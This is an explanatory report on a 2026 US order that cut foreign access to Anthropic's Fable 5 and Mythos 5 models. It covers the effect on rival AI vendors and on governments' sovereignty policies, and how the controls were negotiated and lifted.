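On the Monday after the order, Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the program Bloomberg Tech that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds", or inquiries. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that the inquiries came from businesses that wanted more than one supplier and from governments worried about losing access, and that investors were asking for advice. According to osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*, Pineau also told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the phone was ringing constantly and "the pipeline is full".

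The order gave Anthropic's foreign competitors a strong sales argument, but there is little evidence that it won them much business. Cohere and the French company Mistral grew quickly through the autumn, as they had before June. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing.

### What Cohere sells

Anthropic's customers use its models remotely, but Cohere's customers can install its models, and the software needed to run them, in their own data centers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that some of these systems have no internet connection and that Cohere cannot reach them or revoke the service (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*).

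Suppose a German insurer has installed a Cohere model this way, and the Canadian government orders Cohere to stop serving foreigners. The insurer would lose updates and technical support, and might not be able to renew its contract, but the copy in its data center would still work the next morning.

Private deployments make up about 85% of Cohere's revenue, according to *Cohere*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Cohere also sells access to models over the internet, and customers who buy only this access could lose it much as Anthropic's customers did.

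Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said in an interview that technology from a single country that sometimes shuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on". He recorded the interview before the order, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, so Cohere was already making this argument when the order provided an example.

Gomez developed the argument during the G7 summit that week. In a commentary for Fortune, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, complained that suppliers often use "sovereignty" as a marketing label, and proposed three tests for it:

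- **The model.** The customer can adapt the model to its own needs and language, and decides when to update it.
- **The data.** The system runs inside the country, and no outside company can get into it remotely.
- **Autonomy.** The customer can move the system to another cloud or to its own machines, and can keep it running if an outside supplier shuts down its service.

Fable 5 failed the autonomy test on June 12. Gomez is right that local hosting alone does not protect a customer from a shutdown. Keeping customers' data in a European data center would not have helped, because Anthropic would still have controlled access to the model.

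The three tests also describe Cohere's products. Customers had wanted Fable 5 mainly for its ability to do difficult work, but the tests don't measure whether a replacement does that work as well as the American model.

A smaller Toronto company, Augure, also told BetaKit that it had seen a large increase in emails and requests. Augure sells an AI service to Canadian professionals with strict confidentiality duties and keeps all their data in Canadian data centers owned by the French company OVHcloud. It advertises that this puts the data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data American companies hold abroad. The June order raised a different problem because it restricted access to the models themselves. Whether a service like Augure's would survive a similar order depends on who supplies its model and where the model runs.

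### Open-weight models

Several developers released or promoted downloadable, open-weight models that June. Training a large model takes far longer than a few days, and The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains that no developer built the four open models it covers in response to the order. Its headline nevertheless says that the models "responded" before Anthropic could restore access.

| Developer | What it did | Connection with the order |
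|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Released North Mini Code, a small coding model, on June 9 | None, since it came three days earlier |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Released Kimi K2.7-Code on June 12 | Same day, but already planned |
| Zhipu (China) | Opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on June 13 | The model already existed, but Zhipu used the launch to comment on the order |
| MiniMax (China) | Made a 50% launch discount on its M3 model permanent | Unclear for the price, but it publicized M3's open weights after the order |

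Zhipu timed its release to 5:21 p.m., the time Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter the day before. It wrote in its launch note that frontier intelligence should not belong only to people a government allows to use it. The New Stack notes that Zhipu published no benchmark results at launch, which may mean it brought the announcement forward. Zhipu released the weights soon afterwards.

China AI Dispatch (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 on Code Arena, where users compare code from two models without knowing which model wrote which. On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, it scored 74.4, against 75.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cost roughly a sixth as much as GPT-5.5. The newsletter also warns that benchmark scores had become a poor guide to how well a model works in practice.

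Kimi K2.7-Code illustrates that warning. Moonshot reported large improvements over its previous model, but a week into the shutdown The AI Daily Brief described the new model's real-world results as mixed. By then, many developers were combining several models to approximate what Fable 5 had done alone.

Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.7-Code, less than a tenth of Fable 5's prices. MiniMax M3 cost $0.30 and $1.20 after the discount, according to Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*. Kilo, which sells programmers access to more than 500 models, wrote on June 15 that M3 had been its third most popular model on the marketplace OpenRouter since the shutdown. It gave no earlier ranking, and M3 had come out only that month, so some of this interest may have been unrelated to Fable 5.

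Switching was fairly easy for some customers. Programmers often use an AI model through a separate tool that gives it files to read and carries out its commands. The New Stack explains that popular tools of this kind accept all three new coding models, so a team can change the address to which the tool sends requests instead of rebuilding its system. The new model may still fail at the hardest tasks.

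### What large customers said

In the week after the order, Reuters interviewed executives at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. Marchandon's *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reports that the restrictions were pushing major European companies to spread their risk faster. But executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data analytics company ChapsVision said they already used American, Chinese and European models together.

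Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and others. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, but said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. ChapsVision uses models from Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. For ChapsVision, sovereignty means having a credible alternative ready if someone cuts off an important service.

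None of the four described giving up American AI. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' digital industries business, said people often confuse sovereignty with economic self-sufficiency, which he called "absolutely not the way to do it". The software companies SAP and Sopra Steria also preferred diversification to isolation.

The French telecom company Orange reacted most strongly, saying the restrictions had made it "patently clear" that Europe needs an AI service it controls and that nobody can switch off on a whim. But it was willing to use Chinese models on its own servers, which it compared to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison is fair for data, since a model run this way does not send any back to China, but a company that installs someone else's model still has to trust how its developer trained it.

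Octave Klaba, chief executive of OVHcloud, called European open models "not impressive" and said that American developers had moved to closed models, leaving only Chinese open ones. He exaggerated the American shift, since Nvidia had recently released Nemotron 3 Ultra with open weights. Kilo reports that it scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51. Klaba's criticism of European models is harder to dispute, and it is notable because he sells European cloud services.

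These companies also wanted to spread their work across suppliers to control costs. AI agents use far more tokens than people typing questions, and the bills were growing quickly. Orange expected executives to be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year, and said Uber had spent its 2026 token budget in four months. Renault said rising costs were forcing it to adapt. A company that sends simple work to a cheap model saves money and gains a fallback, so it is hard to tell how much of the diversification the order caused.

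The IT services group Capgemini told Reuters that most AI providers were developing alternatives to remote access because the European market was too large to lose, but that this was still a work in progress.

### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other American companies

DW reported that the order had puzzled Silicon Valley executives. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have campaigned publicly for or against it, and they had reasons to do either.

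OpenAI had the most obvious opportunity because GPT-5.5 was still available. Kilo recommended it first among its substitutes for Fable 5. In Kilo's tests before the shutdown, the two models had similar overall coding ability when GPT-5.5 was set to reason at length. But a foreign company that moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 still depended on the US government's permission, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment once it had a model as capable as Mythos.

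Google and Microsoft sell competing AI but also work closely with Anthropic, and both helped draft its jailbreak severity scale. Separately from the order, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 soon after the launch because of Anthropic's data retention policy, according to a headline listed with MSV's *US ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Smaller American companies were more willing to use the shutdown in their marketing. Kilo told customers that the most capable model was not necessarily the one they could rely on, and promoted its own catalog as the answer. Yash Patel, chief executive of Applied Compute, said the incident had "highlighted the significance of owning your own model", according to Ground News' *Sovereign AI?*. American customers had also lost Fable 5, so they shared foreign customers' worry about a sudden shutdown.

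### Did the demand last?

Inquiring about a model does not commit a customer to buying it. A large company may take months to test a new model, check its security and negotiate a contract, so most of the people who called Cohere in June could not have become paying customers before Fable 5 returned on July 1. Later financial results are a better measure of whether Cohere gained business.

| | Known or reported by June 2026 | September or October 2026 |
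|---|---|---|
| Cohere's annual recurring revenue | $240 million in 2025, up 287% in a year | Up more than 165% in the year to September |
| Cohere's valuation | About $20 billion for the planned merged company | $20.5 billion, before new money |
| Mistral's revenue goal for the end of 2026 | $1 billion a year | $1 billion a year, possibly more |
| Mistral's business customers | More than 100 | More than 125 |
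| Mistral's valuation | $23.2 billion, in funding talks | About $24 billion |

Annual recurring revenue is what a company would earn in a year if its current subscriptions and contracts continued unchanged. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* takes the 2025 figure from an investor memo that CNBC obtained, and says Cohere declined to comment. Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026) reports the later figure from Cohere's own funding announcement.

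More than eight of the twelve months covered by that later figure came before the order. CNBC reported that Cohere's recurring revenue grew by more than 50% a quarter during 2025, which allows a rough estimate of the growth in 2026 alone. If revenue grew by exactly 50% in the last quarter of 2025, it was about $160 million at the end of September 2025. Growth of 165% would have brought it to about $424 million a year later. Cohere would then have added about $184 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $178 million in all of 2025.

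Cohere was adding revenue somewhat faster in dollars, but its percentage growth had slowed from an average of about 40% a quarter in 2025 to about 21%. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. The order may have helped keep growth high, but these figures do not show a surge. Sacra attributes the growth to new customers, and to existing ones buying more, after Cohere launched North, its platform for AI agents.

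Cohere also announced that it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. This implies that it had only about 15 in the autumn of 2025, when its recurring revenue was already well over $100 million. Either a few very large contracts brought in nearly all the money, or Cohere leaves many customers out of its count. Either way, the increase is a poor measure of how many companies turned to it after June.

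In October, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, with the Canadian government among the new investors. But the round's leader, the German retail group Schwarz, had committed its share in April, when Cohere announced that it would acquire the German developer Aleph Alpha. The two companies signed their merger agreement on September 16, subject to regulatory approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). The Financial Times had valued the combined company at around $20 billion, almost exactly the valuation investors accepted in October.

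The desire for digital sovereignty was also driving Mistral's sales months before the order, according to The Decoder, which reported in February that the company was aiming for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the order "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about" (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). A month earlier, he had warned French lawmakers that Europe risked becoming a "vassal state".

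In September, Mensch's target was still $1 billion, though he expected to beat it if trends continued. The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that growth was strongest in Asia and North America. If fear of American control had been the main reason for Mistral's growth, the strongest growth would most likely have been in Europe, although Canadian and Asian customers had also lost access to Fable 5.

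Mistral's funding round was also in progress before the order could have influenced it much. By June 16, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a $23.2 billion valuation (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). It closed the round in September on nearly the same terms. The order may have reassured investors who were already interested, but it did not noticeably raise the price they paid.

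Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $5 billion between the second quarter and the third, several times what Mistral hoped to be earning in a whole year. Anthropic's growth slowed, though, and some customers may have moved part of their work elsewhere without leaving Anthropic entirely. No published market-share figures appear to isolate the effect of the order, and neither Cohere nor Mistral has said how many of June's inquiries became contracts.

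Companies can also respond to the risk without switching to Cohere or Mistral. Nolan reported in August that the shutdown had accelerated a move toward systems that let companies swap one model for another. In response to the order, a bank might keep Claude for most work but test a second model every month. This shift is probably the order's most lasting commercial effect, but also the hardest to measure, because hardly any of it would appear in competitors' revenue.

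### Weaker models and American chips

Sovereign AI appeals to businesses for much the same reason as insurance. A hospital or bank pays extra, or accepts a somewhat weaker model, to avoid a rare but expensive interruption. The order made such an interruption much easier to imagine, but the one it caused was short. Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a tested fallback would have been enough for many customers.

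How much performance a customer gives up depends on the supplier and the task. According to Nolan, Mistral's Large 3, released in December 2025, came close on some benchmarks to what OpenAI's models had achieved a year and a half earlier. Mistral argues that most business work does not need the most advanced model. That argument is reasonable for tasks such as reading scanned documents, but much less persuasive for finding software flaws, the ability that made European companies and governments want Mythos. The law firm Mishcon de Reya told British clients that no domestically available model could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap would not close quickly.

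The strongest open alternatives came from China, so a European company that wanted both independence from Washington and good performance often had to accept a Chinese model. In August, Mistral announced that it would sell the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to its customers. Mensch defended the decision, saying it gave customers a choice while regional controls protected their data. Customers can run GLM-5.2 without permission from Beijing, but they depend on its Chinese developer for the next version.

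Running a strong model also takes expensive hardware. Cohere's North Mini Code fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data center processor, but it scored only 27.6 on the index where GLM-5.2 scored 51. Kimi K2.7-Code's files take up about 595 gigabytes, and running it requires a server with several powerful processors. Most companies outside China get those processors from Nvidia. Mistral's new computing capacity runs on Nvidia hardware, and its technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, told Nolan that Mistral had no plans to make its own chips soon. In July, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, giving it another important tie to an American company.

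Depending on American chips is less dangerous in the short run than depending on a remote model. If the United States stopped selling Nvidia processors to France, the chips already in French data centers would keep working, and Mistral's customers would notice no immediate change. But Mistral would struggle to train larger models or serve more customers, and its products would fall further behind over a few years. A customer can therefore protect itself from a sudden shutdown by running a model on its own machines, but it cannot escape American export controls altogether.

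Gomez accepts that few countries could own every part of an AI system. He wants democracies to share the work through alliances and concentrate their money on a few "champions", presumably including Cohere. The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Nolan cites, so spreading the rest over dozens of national projects would probably produce weak models. But concentrating it in a few companies would leave most countries renting from a foreign supplier again, unless they insisted on receiving copies of the models.

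Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the largest American systems. She told Nolan that if the difference in ability is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the cost, and suggested smaller models that need less electricity and smaller data centers. Such models could work well for a hospital's paperwork, but Mythos 5 would be harder to replace if the hospital wanted it to find flaws in its software before attackers did. Cohere has since proposed to acquire AISLE, a security company, to strengthen what it offers businesses and governments in that area.

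## How did governments outside the United States respond?

In the days after the order, officials in Brussels, London, Ottawa and New Delhi said their countries depended too heavily on American AI. Nearly all the funding and policy they cited, or that the press presented as a response, predated June 12. Several of these governments also asked Washington to restore access, because Mythos 5 could find flaws in their computer systems.

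### The European Commission and member states

The European Commission responded on Sunday, June 14. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, agreed that powerful new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but called this a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also said the order further illustrated why Europe needed to strengthen its "technological sovereignty" (Foo and Bayer, Reuters).

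According to DigiconAsia, the Commission had published proposals for doing so about ten days before the order, which then gave officials a new argument for binding rules instead of voluntary pledges. Progress had been slow until then. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that the EU had scaled down its plans for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centers, and had repeatedly delayed a law on cloud computing and AI.

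The angriest reactions came from party politicians, especially likely candidates for the French presidency. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* quotes Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and Jordan Bardella on the far right, who urged support for Mistral. Gabriel Attal, the candidate of President Emmanuel Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Shamir. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders also called for sovereign AI, meaning AI a country can run without a foreign government's permission.

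The French AI and Digital Council, France's national advisory council on AI, called the order a significant step towards making it normal to cut off access to foreign services in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on June 15. It also recommended ways to increase European digital autonomy.

### Britain

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to eventually drop the restriction for every country instead of making exceptions, as he later did for Fable 5.

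On June 16, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's growing dependence on American companies in health, education and security made the country vulnerable. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not address the security question directly. Lloyd instead listed £1.6 billion of spending on sovereign AI, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of that, £500 million was for British AI firms and £1.1 billion was for an AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

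None of this money was a response to the order. The £500 million fund already existed, and only four days after Lutnick's letter, Lloyd described the hardware plan as already announced. The plan was probably one of the sovereign AI announcements that University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) places at London Tech Week, in the days before the shutdown.

Some peers wanted the government to go further. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said it could train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Lloyd promised to raise the proposal with her department, but said sovereignty also meant having technologies, particularly hardware, that other countries could not do without. Another peer wanted the AI Security Institute (AISI) to have legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. Lloyd answered that each sector's existing regulators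 were best placed to handle the risks.

### Canada, India and China

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney used the order to argue for a wider choice of suppliers. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", he told reporters on June 14, but he said it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The Next Web reports that at the G7 summit that week he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider.

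Canada had launched a national AI strategy on June 4, eight days before the order. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, says the strategy would build a "sovereign AI foundation" and help Canadian AI companies grow. The government's October investment in Cohere fits that strategy, so it is hard to attribute to the order.

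Press accounts exaggerated India's response. Business Today (2026) linked the order to the government's support for 12 AI projects under the national IndiaAI Mission. The support it lists totals about 22 billion rupees, nearly half of which goes to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. But Entrepreneur had named the same 12 developers in 2025, when IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the last eight. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government paper dated February 4, also describes 12 Indian models as already in development.

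The program has since grown. In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. The stated aims are to strengthen India's AI industry and create jobs.

The Chinese government does not appear to have commented officially on the order. A week before it, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). Anthropic already barred use of its products in China, so the order did not remove any official access there.

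### The "trusted partners" idea at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains from June 15 to 17. At the opening dinner, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick that "trusted partners" should be able to use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The reports do not identify which country raised the idea first. Macron became its most visible supporter. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on it with leaders and technology executives on June 17 and discussed options with Amodei.

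The partners could have been countries or individual companies. Diplomats said in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) that the partners would have used the models to defend better against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. The reports do not mention any agreed terms, such as which models the scheme would cover or whether Washington could still withdraw access at short notice.

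Macron argued that wider access was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could switch it off at any moment, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). The article also reports a milder speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, who said that Europe's use of the best models benefited both sides and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

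Allies that joined the scheme would get a useful tool but would remain dependent on American approval. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that Washington would decide which allies qualified, for which uses and on what conditions, and might give some less access than others.

The summit did not produce an agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but in mid-July Bitter still called the trusted-partner program a "reported" initiative.

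The phrase did come up in US talks with India, which is not a G7 member. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, met US officials in Washington in late June and told them that India could not have "abrupt cutoffs". Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* reports Krishnan saying afterwards that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports him describing a narrower assurance, that the United States would not cut off technology once it had provided it. This narrower assurance was of little use for Mythos 5, because India was still trying to get access to it.

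On June 26, the day after Krishnan spoke, the United States let the first trusted partners, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued that India should ask for the treatment given to allies, or at least for transparent rules, instead of accepting access at Washington's discretion. A University of Surrey paper similarly advised Britain to negotiate guarantees between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

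### What foreign defenders lost

Shamir, an analyst at the research organization RAND Europe, expected the loss of Fable 5 to do little economic harm, because other models could do most of the same work and European public bodies did not yet depend heavily on American AI. He made an exception for some cyberdefense work.

The foreign hospitals, utilities and other organizations in Project Glasswing could probably keep using Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. They lost access to an improved model that had been out for three days.

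Governments outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5. After the US government lifted the controls on June 30, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on July 2 Anthropic was still arranging with the US government to include international partners. Techzine lists NATO among the roughly 200 organizations in the program but does not say when NATO got Mythos 5.

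The position of three public bodies is clearer.

| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release | Reportedly did not receive a later version, Mythos 5.1 |
| ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) | Had an offer of Mythos but could not yet use it | Was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, but did not have Mythos 5.1 |
| Indian government | Had reportedly joined the countries with access to Mythos Preview | Was still seeking Mythos 5 in early July |

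The report about India's earlier access comes from NDTV Profit, as cited by The Wire. A few weeks later, Krishnan described India as one of the trusted countries exploring participation in Glasswing, which is hard to reconcile with that report.

Accounts also conflict on whether ENISA had access to Mythos before the order. Chatham House wrote that the EU lost access days after Anthropic offered it. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have it. The Commission said on July 1 that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The order therefore interrupted negotiations over access that ENISA did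 not yet have.

ENISA waited more than three months for access, but the controls lasted 18 days, so the order also explains only part of the delay. Techzine reports that the two sides spent months arguing over the nature and scope of the access. OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model within about a week of releasing it in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then the Commission could enforce the EU AI Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, and it had said it would seek access if necessary. It has not said whether this helped persuade Anthropic.

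### Did allies gain from American control?

A minority of European commentators and politicians saw some benefit in the order. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that "Europe is better off without these models" because they posed serious cybersecurity risks and lacked sufficient safeguards. One member of the House of Lords defended the US government, saying that it had used the laws it had to act urgently on a security flaw, without any "sinister or hidden agenda", and that American companies had lost the models too.

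Christakis, who studies AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, is more cautious. He considers the order AI-safety enforcement in substance, and says European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning of this kind. He does not think Washington was targeting Europe. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. Export controls let them quickly restrict foreigners' access but gave them no obvious power over Americans using the models at home.

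He does not defend the way the government acted, particularly its secrecy and its failure to warn allies. He also objects that nationality is a poor test of danger, because the order covered a French expert protecting a hospital but not an American cybercriminal. He rejects Salla's conclusion as advice for the present, since European defenders need the best available tools for finding flaws. Shamir agrees with him on this.

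The published evidence does not show that Fable 5's safeguards failed seriously enough for allies to gain from a worldwide shutdown. Such a failure would have let criminals use the model against European hospitals as easily as American ones. The case that allies gained is even weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to approved defenders. On June 26, when officials could choose whom to readmit, they readmitted only American organizations. This counts against Christakis's view that nationality mattered only because of the legal tool.

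### Policies that officials link to the order

India is the clearest case of a government that changed its practice and cited the order as a reason. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the country's IT ministry began using other advanced models to test critical code for weaknesses. Krishnan estimated that these models were 60–70% as capable as Mythos, and said India could not wait for Washington to admit it to Glasswing. Officials told Gupta that the episode showed the risk of relying on foreign firms for national cybersecurity, and that India's own capability could no longer depend on outside approval.

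The ministry also encouraged government departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity, though this recommendation is less closely connected to the order. India does not appear to have withdrawn either policy.

The Commission and ENISA are preparing a European plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would address one of the obstacles ENISA faced in June, the lack of a secure way to use Mythos. But that obstacle existed before Lutnick's letter, and Techzine does not report that the Commission presents the plan as a response to the order.

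## How was the order lifted, and on what terms?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order in two letters. On June 26 he let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic improved Fable 5's safeguards and made several commitments, most of which extended work it was already doing. Neither side has published the detailed terms, and Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

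### The negotiations

According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick called Amodei on June 12, at President Trump's direction, to warn him that a letter was coming. Amodei later realized that the letter would in effect force Anthropic to take the models offline, and when he called back that night, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

This account comes from an unnamed US official. If it is right, the government still wanted the complete withdrawal it had asked for that afternoon, and restricted foreign access to get it. That would help explain why Anthropic did not readmit verified Americans in the following weeks, since doing so would have defeated the order's purpose.

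Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, spoke with Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross several times that weekend. Anthropic also sent engineers to Washington. Commerce teams led the technical talks, which included the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos. One source told Axios that the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

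Brown could go through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists, and he became more prominent as the talks grew more technical. A source denied that Amodei ever stepped aside. But both of Lutnick's June letters easing the controls were addressed to Brown, which suggested to the law firm Spencer Fane that the two sides had negotiated around the political friction with Amodei.

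The talks took longer than Anthropic expected. In the week after the order, Chris Ciauri, its international head, said in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return "in the coming days", according to Android Authority. The US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had resolved everything and was only fine-tuning. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The official had an interest in presenting the government's tests as necessary, but the account explains what the two sides were still working on after the first week.

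Fable 5 became available again on July 1, according to Anthropic's announcements and the system prompt (standing instructions) it wrote for its later model Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026) quoted that prompt in August. Reports that Fable 5 returned on June 18 are wrong, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) retracts one of them.

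### The letter of June 26

Lutnick wrote on June 26 that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios quotes the main passage of the letter. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to:

- the organizations named in an annex to the letter
- those organizations' foreign employees
- Anthropic's own foreign employees.

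Suppose an American bank on the list employed an Indian security engineer on a work visa. She could use Mythos 5 as soon as Anthropic reconnected the bank. If she worked for an outside contractor instead, it was less clear whether she could use it, because the exemption mentioned only employees. A foreign engineer at a bank that was not on the list still needed a license to use the model.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which broke the story, reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. DW instead described a small group of American cybersecurity firms,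 which is hard to reconcile with Semafor's more detailed account.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He also wrote that the other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 therefore still needed a license.

As a result, for the next few days approved companies could use Mythos 5, the less protected version of the model, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, the safer one. On paper, Anthropic's foreign engineers could also work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the version that needed repair.

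Freeing Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since Anthropic could name every Mythos 5 customer, though it could already do so on June 12. Better filters on Fable 5 could not have made Mythos 5 safer, because Mythos 5 is meant to answer cybersecurity requests. The clearest change was in who controlled the list of approved organizations. Before the order, Anthropic had reportedly added about 50 organizations to the administration-approved list. Under the June 26 letter, it could not add anyone foreign without a license or a change to Lutnick's annex.

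Fable 5 needed more approvals. On June 27, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that most agencies thought the model could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court and had an opportunity to delay the release. Lutnick lifted the controls three days later, so the Pentagon either agreed quickly or could not stop him.

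### The letter of June 30 and the return of Fable 5

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and recorded three commitments by Anthropic. According to DW, which cites Reuters, the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The June 26 letter had already mentioned work on "protocols and standards and releases", without giving details.

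Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day to users worldwide on its own platforms, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services followed soon after. Anthropic announced no nationality check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce, particularly about access by foreign nationals. The order formally concerned foreigners' use of the models, yet foreign users could use Fable 5 on July 1 much as they had on June 11. This fits the official's claim that Lutnick's goal on June 12 was to get the models offline.

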